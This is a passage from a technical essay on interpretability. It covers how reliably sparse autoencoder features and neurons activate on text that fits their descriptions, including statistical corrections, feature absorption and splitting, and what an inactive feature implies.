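| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.72–1.00 |
| 40 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.71–0.87 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.77–0.82 |

If a feature activates on eight of ten sampled passages that fit its description, its true consistency could be as low as 0.5 or as high as 0.9. Even if it activates on all ten, its true consistency could still be 0.75.

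The formula assumes independent passages, which ten sentences from a single request to a language model are not. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two passages from the same request, n passages are worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a fairly modest ρ of 0.2, ten passages are worth between three and four. Asking for more passages in the same request helps little, since the value can never exceed 1/ρ, or five in this case. Several different writers, prompts or corpora would help more.

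Averages over many features are much more precise than scores for single features. With ten texts for each of about 2,000 features, this kind of sampling error in the average is well below 0.01. A study can therefore correctly find that one SAE has a higher average consistency than another without being able to identify which individual features are consistent.

### Test passages that don't really fit

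More passages don't help if some of them shouldn't be in the test. Suppose that a share e of the test passages don't fit the description, because the writer misunderstood it or the judge wrongly accepted them. The feature activates on a share c of the passages that do fit, which is its true consistency, and on a share f of those that don't. The measured score m is the weighted average

m = (1 − e)·c + e·f

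With e = 0.2 and f close to zero, a perfectly consistent feature scores only about 0.8, and a feature with a true consistency of 0.5 scores about 0.4. If the feature is active on much unrelated text, the score can instead be too high. With f = 0.7, which is possible according to the table of passage lengths, a feature with a true consistency of 0.3 scores 0.38.

Here e is the share of accepted passages that don't fit the description, and it can be far higher than the judge's error rate on all passages. In the earlier corpus example, a judge who wrongly accepted 1 percent of non-fitting text produced a test set in which half the passages didn't fit.

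Solving for c gives a correction:

c = (m − e·f) / (1 − e)

With e = 0.2 and f = 0.02, a measured score of 0.6 corrects to 0.75. With e = 0.3, it corrects to 0.85, so a rough guess at e isn't good enough.

Control examples help to estimate these quantities. For a concept that a program can recognise, such as Arabic script, a researcher can run the usual writer or judge and then check the resulting passages with the program. If only 80 percent contain Arabic, even a perfect Arabic feature will score about 0.8, so a measured score of 0.78 is close to the ceiling. Passages that fit other descriptions can serve as negative controls, and the share of them that activates the feature estimates f.

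For most concepts, people have to estimate e by reviewing the test passages. Mixing in real activating examples shows how strict the reviewers are. In Tian and colleagues' human check, 83 percent of the real examples got the top rating, and 96 percent got one of the top two ratings. A reviewer's acceptance rate for test passages should be compared with the rate for real examples, not with 100 percent.

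The formula doesn't account for fitting passages that the judge wrongly rejects. Random rejections don't bias the score, but a judge is more likely to reject subtle examples, and the feature may fail to activate on those too. Suppose 60 of 100 fitting passages are obvious and 40 are subtle, and the feature activates on 90 percent of the obvious passages and 30 percent of the subtle ones. Its true consistency is 0.66. If the judge rejects half of the subtle passages at random, the measured score is 0.75.

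### Repeating the whole procedure

Van der Ben and colleagues tested how much such choices matter in practice. They used four scores (simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity), none of which is consistency, although all of them depend on a choice of text and a judge. They aimed for about 250 features per condition in each of the two models, and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- the corpus, using the four sources described above
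- the draw, meaning which ten of a feature's 100 strongest passages they used, with five random draws
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description
- the SAE architecture, with three designs

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The researchers then estimated how much of the variance in the scores came from each source, in percent.

| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
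|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. The main text gives somewhat different ones, such as 59 percent instead of 50 for the effect of the draw on Pythia's simulation scores, but the overall pattern is the same. In every row, the four procedural choices together account for more of the variation than architecture does, but individually they don't always. For detection on Apertus, architecture mattered more than either the explainer or the wording. The shares in each row add up to about 100 percent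 without counting differences between features, so they show the relative size of the five sources' effects, not how much of a feature's score is noise.

One Pythia feature shows how unstable a score can be. The explainer's descriptions of it across the five draws were similar, all related to formal or technical writing. But its simulation score was −0.316 for "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" and 0.707 for "Technical questions or discussions, often from forums". Both the wording and the passages changed with each draw. A second feature suggests that the passages matter more. Three of its descriptions are identical as printed, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but their simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. In general, paraphrasing a description while keeping the passages fixed had little effect on simulation scores.

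But the averages suggest that something other than ordinary sampling noise was involved.

| Average score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia, simulation | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus, simulation | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Pythia, detection | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Apertus, detection | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

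The five simulation averages vary widely, in almost the same way in two unrelated models, and purity has a similar shared pattern. Each average covers more than 150 features, so random variation that was independent for each feature would mostly cancel out and leave the averages nearly equal. Some property of each draw, perhaps the comparison passages or their order, must therefore have affected most features at once. The large effect of the draw may be partly specific to this experiment, so the draw may not account for half the variance in other studies' simulation scores.

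Detection scores look much steadier, but partly because they were so low. The feature with the widely varying simulation scores had detection scores between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. With ten activating and ten random passages, 0.65 means about 13 correct judgements out of 20. If nearly every feature gets about 0.6, the score will be stable but not very informative about any of them.

To measure this, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

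ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

An ICC near 1 means that features keep their scores when the procedure changes. Detection had an ICC of 0.82 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus across paraphrases, but only 0.18 and 0.07 across draws. Fuzzing had ICCs of only 0.24 and 0.27 even across paraphrases, which suggests that it is sensitive to wording.

The ten features with the highest simulation scores also varied between draws, with about as much overlap as two random sets would have. The overlap was no better than chance even between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. But about nine of the ten features with the highest detection scores on Pythia stayed the same across paraphrases.

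Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with new draws, and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap between top features is less than twice what chance would give. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer. The same check would work for consistency, but researchers should also report the firing threshold, the passage length and an estimate of the judge's errors.

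### When every description scores near chance

Low scores can be hard to interpret without controls, as a small 2026 experiment shows. It compared three ways of describing 40 features, chosen at random from the roughly 262,000 in an SAE trained on Gemma-3-27B. One method gave the explainer the five passages that activated a feature most strongly. The other two instead used text from a separate network that puts a model's internal states into words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied them in detection and fuzzing tests.

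All three methods scored close to chance on both tests. On an embedding test, the descriptions were barely closer in meaning to activating passages than to other passages, and for about 40 percent of features they were further from the activating ones.

The choice of passages may explain part of this. The explainer worked from the five strongest examples, but the test used the sixth to the fifteenth. One feature's top three passages were about Redbubble, an online marketplace, and the method that used activating passages produced a description centred on that name. The fourth passage resembled a honey shop's FAQ, the seventh was a note about software fixes and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit. Nobody could have predicted the last two from a description of the Redbubble passages.

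The split probably isn't the whole explanation. EleutherAI's Delphi software, which also did the scoring here, produced descriptions with an average detection score of 0.85 in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison. The two experiments used different models, SAEs and numbers of examples. Any of these differences could have contributed, as could a fault in the scoring.

A simple positive control, scoring each description on the five passages the explainer saw, would narrow this down. High scores would mean that the scorer works and the descriptions don't extend to weaker activations. If the scores were still near chance, the next step would be to run the same scorer on a few features with obvious descriptions, such as a feature that activates only on a particular word.

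## Why a feature fails to activate on examples that fit

A low consistency score can come from a fault in the description or in the feature, and the score doesn't show which. The missed passages usually give a better indication, because different faults produce different patterns of misses.

| Cause | Typical misses | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The description is too broad | passages that lack something all the activating ones have | add the missing condition and measure both rates again |
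| The description names a topic but omits a word form or context | passages on the topic, but in other words or settings | vary the topic and the form separately |
| Absorption | a few specific words or subtopics | look for another feature that carries the concept there |
| Splitting | all passages of one subtype | check whether two features identify the concept much better than one |
| Several concepts at once | passages that add details to the concept | remove the added details |
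| Noise | no visible pattern | make trivial changes to the passage |

### Descriptions that are too broad

EleutherAI's "stop" feature activates on the word only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose 1,000 passages in a corpus contain "stop", and in 250 of them it follows one of those two words. The feature is active on 240 of the 250 and on nothing else. The description "the word 'stop'" has a consistency of 0.24, and "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" has one of 0.96. Both descriptions have an activation specificity of 1, since every activating passage fits both.

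The unchanged activation specificity shows that the longer description is a real correction. Suppose 150 of the 240 activating passages contain "don't". The description "'stop' after 'don't'" could also have a consistency of about 0.96, but its activation specificity would be only 0.63 because it excludes the other 90 passages.

A researcher can find the missing condition by changing one element of a passage at a time. If the feature is active on "please don't stop" but not on "please stop" or "the bus stop", it probably depends on the negation. Han and colleagues tested the "can't" feature this way.

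### Descriptions that name the wrong property

Some descriptions cover only part of the real pattern and also cover examples outside it. *DECODE* gives the example of a feature that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". The right description is "misspellings", but an explainer that focused on meaning might write "personal correspondence". The feature would then fail to activate on every correctly spelled letter and would activate on misspelled text about other subjects, so both rates would fall. Narrowing the description, for example to letters between relatives, would not help.

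A letter and some tax advice, each in a correct and a misspelled version, are enough to test for this fault. If the feature is active on both misspelled passages and neither correct one, it responds to spelling rather than topic. Other features activate only when a particular topic and form occur together. For example, a feature might activate on the word "motion" only in reports of court proceedings. The description "court proceedings" would have low consistency because most such text doesn't contain the word. In a similar test, using a court report and a passage on another topic, each with and without "motion", the feature would be active on only one of the four passages.

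The automatic scores can hint at the cause. *DECODE* suggests that a high detection score with a low fuzzing score means the explainer recognised the right kind of passage but overlooked the tokens that matter. People overlook them too, and one of the experts who tested the *DECODE* software said that surface patterns were easier to miss than patterns of meaning.

### Why a narrow description can score near one

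A description can be too narrow and still get a perfect consistency score, because the test includes only passages that fit it. Suppose a feature activates on 1,000 passages about mathematics, 20 of which are about quadratic equations, and these 20 are the only passages about quadratic equations in the corpus. The description "quadratic equations" has a consistency of 1. But its activation specificity is 0.02, and anyone who relied on it would wrongly expect the feature not to activate on the other 980 passages.

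A narrow description can also hide a defect in the feature. If the same feature were inactive on all algebra text except quadratic equations, the consistency of "mathematics" would be below one, but the score for "quadratic equations" would not change. Passages just outside a description, like those Liu and colleagues used to measure boundary rejection, show when the description is too narrow, but finding the gap in algebra requires a description broad enough to include algebra.

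### Why sparsity rewards feature absorption

An SAE feature can fail to activate on examples that fit its description even when training has worked as intended. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found features that seem to represent one clear concept but are inactive on some apparently arbitrary examples of it. On those examples, a more specific feature is active and also represents the general concept. They call this "feature absorption".

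It arises when one concept implies another. Every passage about algebra is also about mathematics, but not every passage about mathematics is about algebra. In a simplified example, the model represents mathematics by a direction m and algebra by a direction a, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Its internal state is m on a geometry passage and m + a on an algebra passage. An SAE with two features to spare can represent these states in two ways:

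1. The intended solution has a mathematics feature with direction m and an algebra feature with direction a. On an algebra passage, both are active with a value of 1, so the total activation is 2.
2. The absorbing solution keeps the mathematics feature but gives the algebra feature the combined direction (m + a)/√2, which also has length 1. On an algebra passage, this feature alone, with an activation of √2, reproduces m + a exactly. The total activation is about 1.41.

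On a geometry passage, only the mathematics feature is active in either solution. Reconstruction is perfect in both, but SAE training also penalises total activation. If λ is the weight of that penalty and p is the share of passages about algebra, absorption lowers the average loss by

λ · p · (2 − √2)

Training therefore favours a mathematics feature that turns off for algebra. The SAE can do this by computing the feature's activation along m − a, which gives 1 on a geometry passage and 1 − 1 = 0 on an algebra passage. A penalty on the number of active features also favours this solution, because on an algebra passage the absorbing solution needs one active feature and the intended solution needs two.

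If algebra makes up 30 percent of mathematical text, the description "mathematics" has a consistency of 0.70, even though every activating example fits it.

Absorption works only because algebra never occurs without mathematics. If the two concepts were independent, the combined direction would add mathematics to passages that contain none, making the reconstruction worse. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known concepts and an SAE with four features. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one concept, present in 5 percent of cases, occur only alongside another, present in 25 percent. The feature for the more common concept stopped activating whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed one in five of the cases it should have covered, a consistency of 0.80. The features for the two concepts that remained independent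 were still perfect.

### The missing word "short"

Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, using the task of naming a word's first letter, where answers are easy to check. One SAE feature seemed to stand for "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81 at picking out such words. But it did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. Instead, a different feature that activates on variants of "short" was active.

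They checked whether the "short" feature was really supplying the missing information:

1. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the model's internal state that best identifies words starting with S.
2. They compared the direction of the "short" feature with the probe's direction. The cosine similarity was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's. But on the word "short", this feature was about five times as active as the main feature usually is, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".
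3. They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. The "short" feature had by far the largest effect.
4. They removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature's direction and repeated the third step. The large effect disappeared.

The last two steps make this strong evidence of absorption because they show that the model depended on the "starts with S" component of the "short" feature to name the letter. Without them, the "short" feature might have been active on the missed passage only by coincidence.

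The rest of the evidence is broader but covers only the first-letter task. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not eliminate it. First-letter features tended to have high activation specificity and low consistency in SAEs with few active features per token, and the reverse in SAEs with many. This fits the explanation, because merging two concepts helps more when only a few features can be active.

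SAEBench includes a test for absorption based on this work. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates it with a general feature that misses three of ten cases, but other features cover all three. The raw absorption score is 30 percent and the general feature's consistency is 0.70, but the SAE as a whole hasn't lost the concept.

The argument from sparsity applies to the SAE with the lowest loss, which training may not find. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on 200 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts. None merged concepts in the way the theory predicts, and none recovered the full set of concepts. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but few of their features matched a true concept. If SAEs for language models sometimes end up in a similar state, some misses will not be caused by a single absorbing feature.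 That would fit the unexplained misses in Anthropic's corpus search.

### Splitting a concept between features

In a larger SAE, several specific features may replace one general feature. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with uppercase "L". If 90 percent of the relevant tokens in a corpus are lowercase and each feature activates on exactly its own tokens, the description "starts with L" has a consistency of 0.90 for the lowercase feature and 0.10 for the uppercase one. The description omits case, and adding it for each feature would bring both scores to 1.

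To detect a split, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the concept from one feature, then from two, and so on. If adding a second feature greatly improves the F1 score, the two features probably share the concept. The improvement was large for L but not for N.

The general feature may disappear altogether. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. Someone who wanted to detect punctuation would then need all three, since each one would miss most of it.

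Other splits follow no sensible boundary. *DECODE* describes a feature in Gemma-2-9B that activates on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature. An accurate description of the first feature would have to mention this exception, but its activating examples don't show it. An expert found it by reading the two features' examples side by side.

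*C²R*, by Jin, Wang and colleagues, attributes both splitting and absorption to how SAEs learn. SAEs are trained to find a good set of active features for each sample separately, and the objective doesn't require them to use the same feature for the same concept every time.

### Passages with several concepts

A feature may activate when a concept appears by itself but not when the passage adds detail. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this by recording which SAE features were active on the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel", then adding up to five compatible adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". If each feature represented one concept, the shovel features would stay active and features for "yellow" would also activate.

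Across 200 such sequences, typically 20 to 60 percent of the features that were active on the plain noun turned off, and more turned off with more adjectives. These figures overstate the problem for descriptions, because some of the lost features may have had nothing to do with shovels. For instance, a feature for the word right after "a" should turn off on the noun when "yellow" takes that position.

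Bolik and colleagues then looked at each lost feature's value before the SAE applies its threshold. A strongly negative value would suggest that the adjective had suppressed the feature, while a value near zero would mean that the feature had merely faded. They also applied the same SAE to earlier layers to check whether the feature had been active there. In the middle layers of their main model, the small Gemma 3 270M, about 60 percent of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer. On the noun itself, about 80 percent of these were near zero and only a few were strongly negative.

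Absorption could explain some of the losses if "yellow shovel" had its own feature, but the pattern was much the same in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that interference between overlapping feature directions can explain losses this large, so the main cause is still unknown. In TopK SAEs, some loss is unavoidable because the number of active features is fixed, so every feature that turns on for "yellow" forces another off.

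The natural way to test an individual miss is to delete the other concepts from the passage and see whether the feature then activates. If the feature is inactive on "a rusty yellow shovel" but active on "a shovel", the description "shovels" is roughly right but predicts activation reliably only for plain mentions of a shovel.

### Noise

Some misses have no visible pattern. To test for noise, a researcher can change details in an example that shouldn't matter, such as a person's name. If the feature turns on and off as a result, and its activation is only just above the threshold when it is on, a better description is unlikely to help.

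Noise is the last explanation to accept, because a pattern that nobody has found looks exactly the same. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to activate on several unrelated things. Many of the odd activations turned out to come right before the word "boat". The analysis tool didn't reveal this because it used only the text before each activation.

### Polysemantic features

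A polysemantic feature can still have high consistency. A well-known polysemantic neuron in an image model responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. If it activates on every cat face, the description "cat faces" has a consistency of 1. The car fronts lower only the activation specificity, which is 0.5 if they make up half of the activating images.

Consistency falls when a neuron has two meanings and its description merges them into a broader category. Suppose a collection has 10,000 images of animals and vehicles, including 500 cat faces and 500 car fronts. If the neuron activates on exactly those 1,000 images, "animals and vehicles" has an activation specificity of 1 but a consistency of 0.10. "Cat faces or the fronts of cars" scores 1 on both measures. A researcher who suspects a merged description can sort the activating examples into groups, then describe each group and test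 each description separately.

### The argument that neurons are orderly

In an essay, Cammarata disputes how common arbitrary mixtures are, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of the poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Cammarata stresses that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

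Cammarata attributes much of the early evidence to the models that researchers studied. When the image model InceptionV1 was new to them, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were. Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures in language models come from neurons that extend from one pattern to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

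A neuron that responds mainly to one subject can still have low consistency if its description is too broad. The Titanic neuron activates more weakly on stories of other voyages and technologies such as steam engines. If an explainer described all this as "ships and steam-age technology", the neuron would be weakly active or inactive on much of the text that fits. Cammarata also reports that a small image network may have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. The description "cars" would be too broad for any of these separate neurons, even if each one activates reliably on its own kind of car.

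Tigges and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by tracing how each neuron interacts with others. They find that most neurons have a single kind of role, or one that matters far more than the rest. They also find some genuinely polysemantic neurons, but note that whether a neuron is polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept.

Shone and Dunlap base their argument on what neurons add to the model's output. Their "John" neuron adds the name "John" in passages about a password cracker and a Gospel author, though it looks polysemantic when judged by those inputs. Its automated description covers only when the neuron activates and doesn't mention "John". The neuron's activations are also negative on both passages, so a test that counts only positive values as active would record two misses.

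If a researcher turned "adds the name John" into a claim about inputs, such as "text where the next word should be 'John'", its consistency might well be low. Shone and Dunlap find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which suggests that other neurons may supply "John" in other contexts. Neurons can be easy to interpret without being especially reliable detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

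Other researchers support parts of this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks models compress concepts in the residual stream, the running state that passes between layers, but not in their neurons, because compression everywhere would cause too much interference.

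The replies so far have focused on how far the results generalise. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss within 2.9 percent of normal, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. Within the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This makes it harder to fully explain a large model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that individual neurons are mixtures. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 percent figure in a separate study. testingthewaters asks what text the findings are based on and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

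### How *DECODE* assigns causes to 16,384 features

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues attempt to diagnose a whole SAE. They built software that helps experts sort features into five categories, and applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

There is no correct description to compare with, so the software relies on agreement. Three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each describe every feature, and each description gets detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. The software splits the descriptions into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. The agreement score is

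agreement = (1/3) · Σₖ Wₖ · (Eₖ − 1)/2

where Eₖ is the number of explainers that contributed to group k and Wₖ is the total weight of its phrases. Each explainer's phrases share a weight of 1. Suppose each explainer writes two phrases. All three agree on one, two of them agree on another, and the last phrase stands alone. The groups then contribute 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the agreement score is 0.67.

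An expert first compares pairs of features with similar directions, looking for arbitrary splits. The expert then decides whether the descriptions of each remaining feature match its activating examples, and if not, why. Three experts each made 138 to 168 judgements in sessions of about two hours, and classifiers trained on those judgements labelled the rest.

| Category | What it means | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
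|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Incoherent splitting | two features divide a concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well-explained | the descriptions capture the shared pattern | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | the descriptions omit a surface pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | the descriptions omit a topic, domain or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | the activating examples share no pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

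In all three sessions, most failures were attributed to noisy features, not to the explainers. The evidence for this is weaker than the totals make it look, because each expert put only 16 to 25 features in the noisy category and the classifiers put the other 7,000 or so there. The researchers compared the labels with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' own labels had an average F1 score across the five categories of 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifiers' labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contains many difficult cases, so the classifiers probably did better on the SAE as a whole. Combining all three experts' judgements gave an F1 score of 0.62.

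A baseline that used only automatic score thresholds found 10 percent of the noisy features in the reference set, while the individual sessions found 67 to 87 percent. The baseline labelled 58 percent of the noisy features as well-explained.

The experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the explainer plays a larger role, since better explainers nearly doubled the average score for features from this same layer. Both results can be right, because about half of the written sentences still failed to activate the features. But each feature in *DECODE* had only 20 activating examples, and some features that looked noisy may follow a pattern that is hard to see in so few examples.

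The low count for incoherent splitting is also uncertain. By default, the software compares only features whose directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. The feature that absorbed "starts with S" on the word "short" had a similarity of 0.12 to the probe for that letter, so a cutoff of 0.40 would probably have prevented its comparison with the main feature.

None of the five categories covers a description that is too broad. The experts saw only activating passages and scores computed from those passages and random ones, so "the word 'stop'" would look like a good description of the "stop" feature. One expert asked for a way to enter new text and see whether the feature activates, which would have exposed the mistake.

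## What can be concluded from a description with low consistency

Low consistency mainly undermines conclusions drawn from a feature's inactivity. If a feature described as "mentions of watermelon" has low consistency, its inactivity is not a reliable sign that the text doesn't mention watermelon. How reliably its activation indicates that the text does mention watermelon depends on activation specificity. Neither consistency nor specificity shows whether removing or amplifying the feature will change what the model writes about watermelon.

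### Inactive features

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence from an inactive feature. If c is the feature's consistency and f is the share of non-fitting passages that activate it anyway, then

odds that the concept is present = odds beforehand × (1 − c) / (1 − f)

In the example of 100,000 passages, c is 0.60 and f is 300 / 99,000, or 0.003, so an inactive feature multiplies the odds by 0.40. The table shows the multiplier for other values of c, with f unchanged.

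| Consistency | Multiplier for the odds | Chance the concept is present, if it was 1% | Chance the concept is present, if it was 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90% | 47% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 1% |

On ordinary text, an inactive feature looks more informative than it is. In the example, 98,700 of the 99,100 passages where the feature is inactive lack the concept, so inferring absence from inactivity is right 99.6 percent of the time. But always answering "absent" without checking the feature would be right 99 percent of the time. This weakness matters most when there is already reason to suspect that the concept is present. If the chance that it is present was 50 percent beforehand, it is still 29 percent after the feature stays inactive.

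A description can get a high simulation score even if the feature often fails to activate on text that fits it, because the test passages seldom include such failures. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001", which would almost always get a perfect score.

It is sometimes unclear whether an inactive feature contradicts its description. One of GPT-4's descriptions in the same study is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which could mean all sentence-ending punctuation or only periods. A neuron that is inactive on a question mark contradicts the first reading but not the second. If half the test sentences end in periods and the neuron activates on exactly those, its consistency is 0.5 under the first reading and 1 under the second. More than 30 percent of the descriptions in that collection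 contain the phrase "related to", which is just as unclear about what should activate the neuron.

### Checking several passages

Checking more text could make up for low consistency if misses are independent. Suppose a document is either about the concept throughout or not at all, and a feature with a consistency of 0.60 is inactive on five of the document's passages. The odds that the document is about the concept are then multiplied by 0.40⁵, or about 0.01. One inactive passage would provide the same evidence at a consistency of 0.99.

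Systematic misses remove most of this benefit. If absorption keeps a mathematics feature inactive on all algebra, five algebra passages provide hardly any more evidence than one. Even a partly systematic pattern limits what repetition can achieve. Suppose that in 20 percent of documents about the concept the feature never activates, and that in the rest it activates on 75 percent of passages. Its consistency is still 0.60, but after n inactive passages the multiplier is

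(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25ⁿ) / 0.997ⁿ

For five passages, this is 0.20 instead of 0.01, and checking more passages never brings it below 0.20. Passages from different subtopics or with different wording are more useful than many similar ones because they are less likely to fall into the same gap.

### Counts and comparisons

Researchers may also count activations to estimate how common a concept is. If π is the share of passages that contain it, then

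share of passages that activate the feature = π·c + (1 − π)·f

In the example, the feature is active on 900 passages and the concept is present in 1,000. These counts are close only because the 300 stray activations offset most of the 400 misses. In a second corpus, 1 percent of passages might also fit the description, but more of those passages might be about a subtype that the feature misses, lowering its consistency to 0.30. The feature would activate on 0.6 percent of passages instead of 0.9 percent, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the concept is a third less common there.

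It is possible to solve the equation for π, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

π = (share that activates the feature − f) / (c − f)

This gives the correct 1 percent for the first corpus, but 0.5 percent for the second if the researcher reuses the first corpus's consistency of 0.60. The correction therefore requires measuring consistency separately for each corpus, which takes the most work in the comparisons that most need the correction.

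### Explanations that combine several features

Misses add up when an explanation depends on several features. Suppose a researcher explains a model's refusals with one feature for dangerous chemicals, one for requests for instructions and one for harmful intent. The explanation requires all three to activate on a request that fits all three descriptions. If each has a consistency of 0.8 and their misses are independent, this happens in

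0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

of cases. With five such features, the figure is 0.33. For three features to activate together 90 percent of the time, each would need a consistency of about 0.97.

Independence is again only an assumption. The three features activate together in 80 percent of cases if they all miss the same requests, but in only 40 percent if no two of them miss the same request. Measuring each feature separately can't narrow this range, so the researcher has to test all three on the same passages.

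The problem is easy to overlook because researchers often build such an explanation from a prompt on which all the features were active, so it fits that prompt. When one of the features is inactive, the model may still refuse because of other features. The explanation could then be right about the original prompt but incomplete as an account of refusals.

Features that can substitute for one another have the opposite effect. If only one of three features needs to activate, and their misses are independent, at least one will activate in 99 percent of cases. Huang and colleagues tried something similar by training a linear classifier on neurons with similar descriptions. Its average F1 score, which combines consistency and activation specificity, rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with sixteen. But with sixteen randomly chosen neurons, the classifier reached 0.69, so with that many neurons,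 most of the success seems to come from training the classifier rather than from choosing neurons by their descriptions.

### Active features

A feature with low consistency can still be informative when it activates. The odds then change by a different factor:

odds that the concept is present = odds beforehand × c / f

Suppose a feature activates on only 100 of the 1,000 fitting passages in the example, and on 10 others. Its consistency is 0.10, so we learn almost nothing when it is inactive. But when it is active, the odds that the concept is present are about 990 times higher, which raises the probability from 1 percent to 91 percent. Such a feature is a good way to find examples of a concept, but a poor basis for claiming that a corpus contains none. The examples it finds won't be representative, because they come only from the part of the concept that activates the feature.

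The figure of 91 percent correct activations applies only where the concept is as common as in the original collection. If the concept is one-tenth as common, and the feature's activation rates with and without the concept stay the same, only about half of the activations will be correct.

Detectors of harmful text need both rates to be high, since they have to catch harmful passages without flagging too many harmless ones. In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could do this without training on labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using their strongest activating passages, their automated descriptions and readouts of what they add to the model's output. These neurons generally beat both similarity search and keyword search, but usually did not beat trained classifiers.

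This suggests that descriptions can help people find useful detectors, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the passages and readouts. The detectors may do worse than trained classifiers because a single neuron fails to activate on some relevant text, which a classifier can catch by learning to combine many signals.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Some of their methods find the behaviour from the weights, by comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. Low consistency matters less for an audit like this than for a monitor, because the auditor can learn where to look from a neuron that doesn't activate on every relevant passage.

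### Reliable activation with an unreliable effect

Even perfect consistency doesn't show that the model depends on a feature. To test that, researchers usually ablate the feature, which means removing its contribution, and measure how the output changes. Low consistency complicates this test too. Removing an SAE feature does nothing on passages where its activation is already zero, so

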